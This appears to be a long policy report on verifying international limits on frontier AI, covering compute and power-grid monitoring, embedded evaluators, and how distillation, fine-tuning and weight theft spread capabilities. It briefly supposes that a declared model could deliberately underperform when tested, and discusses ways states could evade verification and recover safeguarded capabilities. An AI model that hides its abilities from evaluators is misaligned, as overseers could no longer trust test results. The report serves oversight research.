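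Baker and colleagues suggest six largely independent sources of evidence for verifying compliance. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Each could in principle be enough by itself, so a cheat would have to defeat all six.

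Most of the verification technology doesn't exist yet. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the chip features and attached devices until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes could start much sooner, but their success would depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed needed years of development.

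Harack and colleagues rate several kinds of agreement, and they are optimistic overall partly because some, such as pooling resources for a shared project, are easy to verify. They judge that states can't yet verify rules on the computing inside data centres but probably could after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they expect verification to remain limited even then. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions in reaching these judgements, including that developers will be able to train large models across scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms will quickly increase what anyone can do with a given amount of computing.

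The second assumption is also the main threat to using compute as a stand-in for capability. If better methods let a developer build the same dangerous model with a hundredth of the operations, the developer can do so without exceeding the limit. Daley calls training compute a warning indicator, "not capability itself", and points out that a model can gain abilities without new training if it has more time to reason. Baker and colleagues warn that even if inspectors can prove that a model used fewer than a given number of operations, someone still has to show that the number addresses the danger. These proposals therefore offer a way to verify a compute limit. To verify a capability limit, inspectors would also have to test the models, which is the evaluators' part of the problem.

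### Why evaluators would inspect the models

Testing directly examines the capabilities an agreement is supposed to limit. A test can reveal a dangerous model that cost very little to train, and it can clear a large model that is harmless. Evaluators have also begun testing models, while most monitoring devices for chips exist only as proposals.

Amodei is a prominent supporter. The first of three steps in his September essay is for every leading company to give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. He calls this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would examine how a company trains its models and the finished product, and would report incidents.

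Outsiders now have several kinds of access, some by law and some by invitation. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, could test the two Astra models with their safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't do.

The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). A company that wants to sell in Europe therefore can't simply decline an evaluation.

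In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government can see the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order says it doesn't create a licensing requirement. But that month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the arrangement a licensing system in practice.

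Six AI companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence at the end of September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The signatories promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves".

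### What evaluators inside a company can see

METR worked at Anthropic under three different sets of access terms in a few months, which shows how much those terms matter.

METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. It could send the model questions and tasks through Anthropic's programming interface, and it received some information from the company. METR concluded that the model was a substantial step above an earlier one, Fable 5.1, on tasks whose results someone can check. It based this conclusion mainly on one machine-learning task and on what Anthropic disclosed in a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. Anthropic could review and edit METR's text before METR approved the final version.

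Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three METR researchers, had less information when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They saw only the company's internal report from August, and Anthropic could veto publication of their review. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. But a reader who sees only published reviews can't tell how many a company has blocked.

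In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessment results. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices, where they use company equipment and internal tools.

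METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first major report under the new terms, came out on 5 November. It states its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Under the terms, METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether the findings depended on it.

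This is Coe and Vaynman's trade-off within one company. Seeing the secrets improved the evaluators' judgement, but everyone else has to trust them. That may be enough for the American public, which can look at METR's record and independence. A rival government would be asked to rely on six people it didn't choose, working from evidence it can't read. An international agreement would probably need inspectors both sides had accepted, but those are the people from whom each side would most want to hide its methods.

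Other companies have moved more slowly. OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of Sam Altman's September promise that OpenAI would match Anthropic's employee-level access. If access is voluntary, each company decides what the promise means. In November Amodei proposed laws covering risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and limits on the speed of development (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

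Each of these arrangements covers only known models. The AI Security Institute tests what a developer gives it. The Commission can require access to a model that is on sale in Europe, and the American framework covers models that a company is about to release. Evaluators inside a company may also notice a project that the company has not announced, but only where the company has let them in. None of these arrangements would reach a model in a secret government laboratory, so Baker and colleagues' second task, the search for undeclared computing, would still be necessary.

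### Where the three views part

Compute verification and model testing cover different gaps, so an agreement could use both. Sceptics would answer that the combination still fails if a dangerous model needs too little computing to be detected, or if a declared model can perform below its actual ability when tested. They would add that states won't accept the inspections.

Whether they are right depends on six disputed questions:

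1. How much physical trace does a developer leave when it gives a model a dangerous capability?
2. How cheaply can someone pass that capability to another model through distillation, or build it into a permitted one through fine-tuning?
3. If a developer removes a capability to comply with a limit, is it really gone, or can someone bring it back?
4. Can testers find a capability that a model conceals?
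5. Can inspectors monitor chips without learning the secrets of the people who use them?
6. How likely must it be that inspectors would catch a violation, and how soon, before a government will accept limits on its own AI?

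## How much physical trace a dangerous capability leaves

The physical trace of an AI capability comes from the computing that produces it, which needs chips and electricity and gives off heat. Training a large model from scratch takes tens of thousands of chips running for months, while training an existing model a little further may take eight chips for a day and a half. The result of that further training could be just as dangerous if the existing model already had most of the relevant knowledge.

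### Two training runs and a centrifuge plant

The rule of thumb for training compute, six operations per weight per word fragment, counts two operations for predicting the next fragment and four for working out how to adjust the weights. Engineers call the weights parameters and the fragments tokens, so the rule is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Training a model with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold above which California's SB 53 regulates developers who train models (Rahman 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*).

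Nvidia's H100, the chip that researchers use as a yardstick, does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and draws roughly 1.4 kW with cooling. At that rate, one chip does 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days. A 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations (FLOP) therefore needs about 32,000 chips, which draw 45 MW and use 97 GWh.

The small case is training an existing model with 70 billion parameters on another billion tokens. This needs 6 × 7 × 10¹⁰ × 10⁹ = 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which eight chips can do in about 36 hours. The table compares both runs with the example centrifuge plant that makes one bomb's worth of uranium in a year.

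| | Average power | Duration | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run of 10²⁶ FLOP | 45,000 kW | 90 days | 97,000,000 kWh |
| Centrifuge plant, starting from natural uranium | 62 kW | 1 year | 540,000 kWh |
| Further training of a 70-billion-parameter model | 11 kW | 36 hours | 410 kWh |

The large run uses about 180 times as much electricity as the centrifuge plant, and the small one uses less than a thousandth as much as the plant. By this measure, a frontier training run is much easier to find than secret enrichment. The small run is nearly undetectable because its 410 kWh is about what an average American household uses in two weeks. Enrichment also leaves uranium dust that inspectors can find later, but a chip looks the same whatever it has computed.

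Inspectors can also use these figures to convert electricity use into computation. At 1.4 kW per chip, a kilowatt-hour powers about 10¹⁸ operations, so a site that used 10 GWh can't have done much more than 10²⁵ FLOP on such chips. The conversion rate changes as hardware improves. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that one of Nvidia's newer liquid-cooled designs needs about half as much power as the H100 for the same work.

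### What a large site shows from outside

Almost all the electricity a data centre uses leaves as heat, and the cooling equipment distinguishes it from other buildings. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW and has cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). The site can fit into 2,000 square metres, and buildings of that size seldom need such equipment. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do.

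Large data centres are easier to identify in satellite images than small ones. In one test, a program for recognising data centres found every one above 10 MW and missed all four below that size. The cooling units for 1,000 chips look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and a hundred chips fit into a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside.

The 45 MW run is more than four times the 10 MW at which satellite detection becomes reliable, as long as nobody tries to hide the site. If somebody does try, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors can't fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. The 32,000-chip run falls inside that range. The 10 MW figure comes from a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

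Wasil and colleagues consider infrared imaging particularly promising because chips give off heat that is hard to mask, even when the building is out of sight. How well this works depends on where the heat goes. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines an extreme case, a 100,000-chip cluster on the seabed drawing 150 to 200 MW. It finds that infrared sensors would probably miss the cluster except in calm, shallow water, and that listening for it would work only slightly better.

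Construction would be much easier to notice. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which require similar pressure hulls. The world has about 60 cable-laying ships, and outsiders can track their transponders. Teague and colleagues therefore think a cheat would be more likely to build underground or inside an industrial site on land.

Large clusters also need constant attention. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. A hidden site twice that size would need technicians nearby for months, and any of them could reveal its existence. Baker and colleagues consider satellite images less robust evidence than whistleblowers.

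### Looking for the load on the power grid

A developer can hide a training run from satellites by splitting it among many small sites, with some loss of efficiency, but each site still needs electricity. Parshall examines how small a site a power company could detect. He starts with a cluster of 16 H100s, the smallest that owners would have to register under a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). With cooling, the cluster draws about 26 kW day and night, as much as 20 American households.

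Electricity, like uranium, can't be copied, which makes it easier to account for. The power entering a neighbourhood's line must equal the amount recorded by customers' meters, plus small losses. If more enters, someone is taking power without paying. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 GWh a year at up to 4,000 sites, each drawing roughly as much power as a cluster of 16 AI chips. The power company BC Hydro located the sites by comparing readings from around 9,000 devices, and cut the theft by more than 80%.

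If the operator pays its electricity bill, the power company's accounts balance, so inspectors have to look at the pattern of use. Most businesses use much more power by day than at night, so their average load is about half their peak. A computing cluster in constant use has an average load close to its peak. Among 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kW, only six had an average above 90% of the peak in a typical month. A power company could give inspectors a short list of customers whose use is this steady.

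The harder case is a cluster whose power use disappears into that of a larger customer. Parshall assumes that the host must use at least five times as much power as the cluster, which leaves about 235,000 possible hosts in the United States for 16 chips. Inspectors would have to visit them at random. If K sites could hide a cluster and k of them do, the chance that n inspections all miss is about

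(1 − n/K)ᵏ.

With K = 235,000 and k = 131, about 5,300 inspections reduce this chance to 5%. The table gives Parshall's estimates for two-year runs, if inspectors want a 95% chance of finding at least one site. He assumes faster chips than those in the examples above.

| Size of run | 16-chip sites needed | Inspections a year | 2,048-chip sites needed | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 | 24,112 | 1 | 329 |
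| 10²⁶ FLOP | 131 | 2,649 | 1 | 329 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,313 | 267 | 12 | 77 |

Splitting a training run among more sites makes each one harder to find but gives inspectors more chances to find one. A 2,048-chip site is easier to find than a 16-chip site because it draws 3.3 MW, and fewer than a thousand American sites are big enough to hide that much power use. For comparison, the American workplace-safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

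By the same formula, if inspectors have a 95% chance of finding at least one site within two years, they have an even chance of finding the first within about six months. The developer gains little by finishing in 90 days instead, because that takes about eight times as many sites, which offsets the shorter exposure.

These numbers favour the inspectors because Parshall assumes that an inspector who visits the right building always finds the cluster, and that small clusters aren't hidden inside very large customers. Without the second assumption, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 6,748 inspections a year. More importantly, he limits his conclusion to countries where the inspectors can trust the power company's data. A government that runs a secret programme may well control the power company too, so the method suits a government that polices its own companies better than one that checks a rival.

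The eight-chip run would escape all this. It draws 11 kW, about as much as a fast home charger for an electric car. It uses 410 kWh in total, which adds less than 0.6 kW to a customer's average load over a month. Sacramento's power company once gave police lists of customers whose load averaged more than 3.8 kW.

### Counting chips instead of buildings

Inspectors can also trace every chip from the factory onward. Wasil and colleagues suggest comparing customs records with what a region's declared data centres need, since a sudden surge in imports would need an explanation. Banks could flag large purchases of AI hardware, as they already report suspicious transfers. Through a related programme, Blue Lantern, the United States checks the buyers of American defence goods before approving a sale and again after delivery.

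Public records already show who owns most frontier AI chips, but not where most of them are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million such chips to the companies that own them. It identified the buildings housing only 15%, or about 3 million chips, though it was looking only for large sites. It attributed 1.12 million of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner to China. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could also trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

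The largest hidden cluster could have at most a million chips, which together could do 10²⁶ FLOP in three days. The 90-day run needs only 32,000 chips, or 0.16% of the world's stock. If inspectors located 99% of all chips, the remaining 200,000 would still be enough for six such runs at once, so the count has to be nearly complete to rule out one large violation.

New chips are easier to track. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Inspectors could track each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. If they did this reliably, no new chips could reach hidden sites, so inspectors would need to search for those sites only once, when the agreement began.

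Existing chips would remain a problem. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that smuggled chips may have no records, and that governments may stockpile chips before an agreement takes effect or refuse to open military data centres. An honest government would struggle to prove that it had done none of this. Barnett thinks chips may spread too widely for anyone to recover them.

### The same result for less computing

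Better methods and data steadily reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains how researchers can measure this change by looking for models that match an older model's capability with less training compute than any before them.

Estimates of how fast the computing power needed for a given result is falling vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found a two- to sixfold improvement a year. Barnett gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year from several studies. If the computing power needed fell threefold each year, a result that now takes 32,000 chips running for 90 days would take only 16 chips running for 90 days after about seven years. If it fell sixtyfold each year, that drop would take less than two years.

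Part of the disagreement may come from the size of the models that researchers compare. Patel and Han (*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, 2026) trained small models, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP each, with published designs and text collections from every year from 2019 to 2025. By 2025, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became 44 times as efficient over six years, or a little under twice as efficient each year.

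Larger training runs may benefit more from new methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated gains to two innovations whose benefits grow with scale. These are the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. If that is right, a developer with a few hundred hidden chips would gain less from new methods than the highest estimates suggest, and a developer with a large declared cluster who wants to stay just below a threshold would gain the most.

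The newest evidence is the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Two days later, METR published its analysis of 13 of these models (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). All the measurements used the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

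A falling loss can result from more computing as well as better methods, so this curve can't directly show how much less computing a given capability now requires. But standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing, would predict a slowdown rather than this acceleration. If better methods are responsible, developers can now train a considerably stronger model without exceeding a compute threshold that a government chose in 2025.

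On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the jump was a single correction, and the rate since February is a poor guide to 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the bend in the curve is an artefact of the measurement, but thinks this unlikely. Ten months of data from one company is too little to show how long the faster pace will last.

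The largest training runs are growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a fixed compute threshold would still cover the leading models. But it would miss later models that use less compute to match what the leading models could do when the threshold was set.

### More computing at the time of use

Pretraining loss also doesn't measure much of what makes recent models capable. On OpenAI's curve, GPT-5.2 scores little better than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from later stages of training and from reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer.

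In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. The two had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good answers. A threshold could include this additional training but not o3's extra reasoning, because that happens after training has finished.

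A single task takes little compute and few chips. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a trillion-parameter model that writes a million tokens of reasoning uses 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, a fifty-millionth of the compute that trained it. Sixteen chips running at full capacity could do this in about five minutes, though in practice they would take longer. Barnett puts the weights of the largest open models at about a terabyte, which would fit in the memory of those 16 chips.

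The gain from extra reasoning varies by task, and testers have to measure it. Barnett adds that a danger requiring very large amounts of reasoning may be possible only on large clusters, where inspectors are already present. The same 16 chips, for example, would need about ten years to generate a trillion tokens. A compute threshold therefore still gives some protection against large-scale use of a model, but much less against a single dangerous answer.

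### Training spread over many sites

Developers normally put all their chips in one place because the chips have to exchange updates constantly. With newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while before exchanging updates with the others. The sites need much less bandwidth, so ordinary internet connections can be enough.

Rahman built a simulator of such training and used it to test MIRI's draft, which would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP. He restricted each site to the equivalent of 16 H100s on a consumer-grade connection and gave the developer two years. In the simulation, passing 10²⁴ FLOP took two sites and $1.6 million of hardware. Passing the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ took 34 sites and $31 million, and California's 10²⁶ took 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion.

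Splitting a run also makes the model worse, because copies that train apart drift in different directions and averaging them loses some of what each has learned. The model also has to be small enough to fit at a single site or a small group of sites. In Rahman's simulation, the 10²⁶ FLOP run produces a model only as good as one an ordinary data centre could train with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer could thus easily pass a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in secret, but training a frontier model this way would be expensive and take about five times as much compute.

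The number of sites needed depends heavily on the assumptions. Parshall adapted the same simulator, gave each site a connection ten times as fast and changed how it calculates one of the penalties. He estimates that a 10²⁶ FLOP run would need 131 sites, or 298 if each must obey the draft treaty's memory limit, while Rahman estimates thousands. Nobody has published a secret frontier run to compare with either estimate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that large runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed training continues to scale, though it also says it is unclear whether distributed training can keep up with the frontier.

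If a developer splits a training run across many small sites, a fixed threshold still sets the same limit, but inspectors can no longer enforce it by watching big buildings. They have to find the small sites or know where the chips went.

### Lower thresholds and better records

Supporters of compute limits argue that governments can respond to all three trends by lowering the threshold as methods improve and by counting chips instead of searching for buildings. Published proposals already differ by a factor of a thousand, with bans starting anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

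Lowering the threshold makes it meaningful again but makes violations harder to detect. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days needs about 320 chips and 450 kW, far below what satellites can detect. A lower threshold also brings many more universities and companies under the rule. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as thresholds fall, the search for hidden sites is the first part of verification to fail. Tracking new chips and monitoring known ones are less affected, because inspectors deal with each chip individually, whatever the size of the cluster.

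Hardware rules can also make splitting a training run across sites less attractive. Rahman recommends that owners register clusters by memory as well as speed, since each site has to hold a large part of the model. Parshall estimates that a memory limit raises the number of 16-chip sites needed for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP from 1,313 to 33,838. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the number rises only from 13 to 15, so the limit mainly hinders the largest runs.

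Another option is to replace compute with a measure that follows capability more closely. Pachocki proposes shared limits based on loss, which would tighten automatically as methods improve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan's reply (2026), publishes Anthropic's curve but points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica reports that Anthropic worries companies under such a limit would put more effort into that later stage of training. Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, and an inspector can measure a model's loss only if somebody hands the model over.

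Governments would eventually need to limit research as well as lower thresholds. Barnett thinks that to restrain AI for more than a few months, they would have to restrict some work on better methods, and that they could interview the fairly small number of researchers able to advance the frontier. These measures would work far less well once AI systems can do the research themselves. He expects that controlling AI through computing would no longer be feasible if a single consumer graphics card were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

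Someone who starts with a capable model may need only eight chips to give it a dangerous capability. MIRI's draft, the strictest of the proposals, would let anyone own eight H100s without registering them. Its ban on further training starts at 10²³ FLOP, about 240 times the size of the small run. A threshold low enough to forbid that run would also forbid much ordinary fine-tuning, and inspectors would still have no practical way to detect the run. Their best chance of preventing it is to control who gets the original model's weights.

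## How distillation and fine-tuning copy a capability

Keeping a model's weights secret doesn't fully prevent others from copying its abilities. Anyone who can question the model can collect its answers and train another model on them. This process, called distillation, gives the second model some of the first one's abilities without the long training run that inspectors might have noticed. Someone can also avoid such a run by fine-tuning weights that a developer has published.

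### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described distillation in 2015, in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, as a way to make a small, cheap model behave like a large one. A model that has to choose among several answers gives each a score and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

Here zᵢ is the teacher's score for answer i, and T is a setting called the temperature, normally 1. The student has its own scores, which give probabilities qᵢ. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss

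L = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln qᵢ,

which is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Where the correct answer is known, a second term can reward the student for that too.

As an invented example, suppose both models have to continue the text "The inspector sealed the" and only three words are possible.

| | container | door | soup | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | |
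| Student before training | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.951 |
| Student after some training | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.753 |

A student that matched the teacher exactly would have a loss of 0.746. The teacher's probabilities contain more information than the best answer alone, because they also show that "door" would make sense here and "soup" would not. Raising the temperature to 2 changes the teacher's probabilities to 0.54, 0.32 and 0.14, so the less likely words count for more in training.

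### Copying from written answers

A company's customers usually can't use the 2015 method, because the company sends them text without the full probabilities. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, explains that "distillation" now also means training a student to predict the teacher's written answers.

Someone who sees only the teacher's text can approximate the original method by collecting many more answers. If the teacher writes "container" once, the untrained student's loss on that example is −ln 0.40, or 0.916, and the example contains no information about the other two words. But if the teacher answers the same prompt a hundred times, about 70 answers will be "container", 25 "door" and 5 "soup", and the student's average loss over them is again 0.951.

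Written reasoning is especially valuable for training a student model. The answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number, while the reasoning behind it can run to thousands of words, and the student can learn from every word. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, thinks a teacher's answers would be very hard to train on without the reasoning. Several companies now hide their models' reasoning or show only a summary, partly for this reason.

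Copied answers are usually only the start of a student's training. Developers then use reinforcement learning on the student's own attempts at tasks. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) points out that this stage needs some initial success to build on. A student that never solves a task in a thousand attempts earns no rewards, so it learns nothing from those attempts. If copied examples raise its success rate to one in fifty, a thousand attempts give it about twenty successes to learn from.

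### Why permitted material can teach a restricted task

Transfer learning means that training on one task improves a model's performance on another. It happens because a model uses the same weights for both. Let g_A be the list of slopes that shows how the loss on task A changes with each weight, and g_B the same list for task B. A small training step on A, with step size η, changes the loss on B by about

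−η (g_A · g_B).

If the model had only two weights, with g_A = (3, 1) and g_B = (2, −1), the dot product would be 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5. With η = 0.01, training on task A would reduce the loss on task B by about 0.05, even though the training data contained nothing about B. If g_B were (−1, 3), the dot product would be zero and training on A wouldn't reduce the loss on B.

Training a model on one task tends to improve its performance on closely related tasks. A model that practises repairing ordinary software gets better at reading unfamiliar code, keeping track of a long task and noticing when a step has failed, all of which it would need to break into a network. An inspector could therefore read all the training material, find nothing forbidden, and still be unable to rule out that the training had strengthened a forbidden skill.

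In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found that training open models on a safeguarded model's harmless answers recovered about 40% of the capability gap between them and an unrestricted frontier model in a hazardous field. For example, if the open model scored 20 before training and the frontier model scored 70, a 40% recovery would raise the open model's score to 40. The benefit shrank rapidly as the training material became less related to the hazardous field, as one would expect if it came from shared skills. Developers might therefore be able to defend against this method by restricting only closely related material, but that material also has many legitimate users.

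Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on misuse of Claude, describes a similar finding from internal research on the company's own models. Distillation from a frontier model also strengthened dangerous biological and cyber capabilities, even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects. The report gives no numbers for the effect, so it's hard to compare with the 40% figure.

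### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, tested whether a student model can pick up a teacher's traits from data with no visible connection to them. They instructed a language model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers, then fine-tuned another copy of the same base model on the lists. When they asked this copy for its favourite animal, it chose the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before the fine-tuning.

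In another experiment, the teacher was a small image-recognition model, and the trait was its ability to recognise handwritten digits. The student trained only on images of random noise, learning to match some of the teacher's outputs that had nothing to do with digits. It then recognised more than half of the digits in a test, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

Both results depend on the teacher and student starting from the same base model. When Cloud and colleagues used different base models, the effect mostly disappeared. A short calculation shows why the shared start matters. Let d be the small difference between the teacher's weights and the base model's, and let J record how the outputs for some prompt respond to a small change in each weight. If training reduces the squared difference between the student's and the teacher's outputs, the first small step changes the student's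 weights by ηJᵀJd. The overlap of that change with d is

dᵀ(ηJᵀJd) = η|Jd|²,

which can't be negative. The step therefore moves the student towards the teacher or leaves it where it is, whatever the prompt was about. In a different base model, the same positions in the list of weights do different jobs, so the calculation no longer applies.

This condition limits the danger, because a company that copies a foreign rival's closed model nearly always has a different base model and so needs answers that are relevant to the skill it wants. But the condition often holds inside a single company and among people who fine-tune the same open model. In those cases, reading the training data isn't enough to establish what a student model could have learned from it. However, nobody has shown that a skill as complicated as network intrusion can pass through lists of numbers, and the digit test used a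 far simpler model.

### How much of the teacher's ability survives

The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, distilled its reasoning model R1 into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the results on AIME (a mathematics contest), MATH (competition problems) and GPQA (difficult science questions). The sizes are the numbers of weights each model uses for each token, though R1 has many more in total.

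| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student comes close to its teacher on all three tests. The smallest keeps most of the teacher's score on MATH but little more than a third on AIME. The loss therefore depends on the task, so an inspector can't assume a small model is harmless because it fails some other difficult test.

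According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. By the usual rule of thumb, training the 32-billion-weight student on that many tokens takes about 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which the eight-chip cluster from the earlier example could do in under three days. Epoch AI estimates that R1 itself took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 5,000 times as much. This comparison leaves out the student's own pretraining, which also took a lot of compute. But Alibaba had already done that pretraining and published the weights, so others could start from those weights and do only the distillation.

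Distillation is less effective at copying everything a large model knows. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's smaller "mini" models often do worse at recalling facts, and would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities. It tentatively guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it. The reduction in compute can be much larger for a narrow skill. The distilled models needed several orders of magnitude less pretraining compute on MATH, and several times less on GPQA.

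That difference matters for capability limits because a treaty would name particular dangerous abilities. A developer who wanted to break it would need to reproduce only one of those abilities, not a whole frontier model.

### Who could notice the copying

There are several ways to copy a capability, and each leaves its evidence with different people.

| Route | What the copier needs | Who could notice |
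|---|---|---|
| Questioning another company's model | Accounts with that company and a student model | The company that runs the teacher |
| Buying saved exchanges | A seller who has kept customers' conversations | The seller, and perhaps the teacher's company |
| Distilling one's own model | Both models | People inside the company |
| Fine-tuning open weights | A downloaded copy and a few chips | People involved in the work |
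| Stealing closed weights | Access to the owner's computers | The owner, if its security team detects the theft |

Copying a model through its outputs leaves a trace because the teacher model runs on the provider's computers. The provider can record who asked what, when, how often and how they paid. Like an exporter's sales records for centrifuge parts, these records identify the buyers but not what they built. The provider can't see the later training, and a customer may have an innocent reason for asking many questions.

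Companies routinely distil their own models, which leaves no records with an outside provider. Lambert writes in Interconnects that Anthropic distilled its large Opus models into the smaller Sonnet so well that Sonnet was for a time the company's best model, and that frontier companies keep some models only to generate training material. Under a capability limit, a developer could pass a forbidden model's key ability to a smaller one, then destroy the original in front of inspectors. To detect the transfer, the inspectors would have to examine the company's training records or test the smaller model.

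Fine-tuning open weights is just as hard to detect from outside. The download looks like thousands of others, and the chips use too little electricity to attract attention. Some companies let customers fine-tune closed models on company servers and can inspect the training data, but they lose this check once the weights are public.

A thief who copies the weights gets everything the original model could do, without the losses of distillation. The owner can notice the theft only while the data is leaving. A terabyte of weights would take more than two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, so a company that watches or limits outgoing traffic has some time to react. Afterwards the thief can run or fine-tune the copy anywhere with enough chips. The owner might also prefer not to tell an inspector about the theft.

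### The campaigns against Claude

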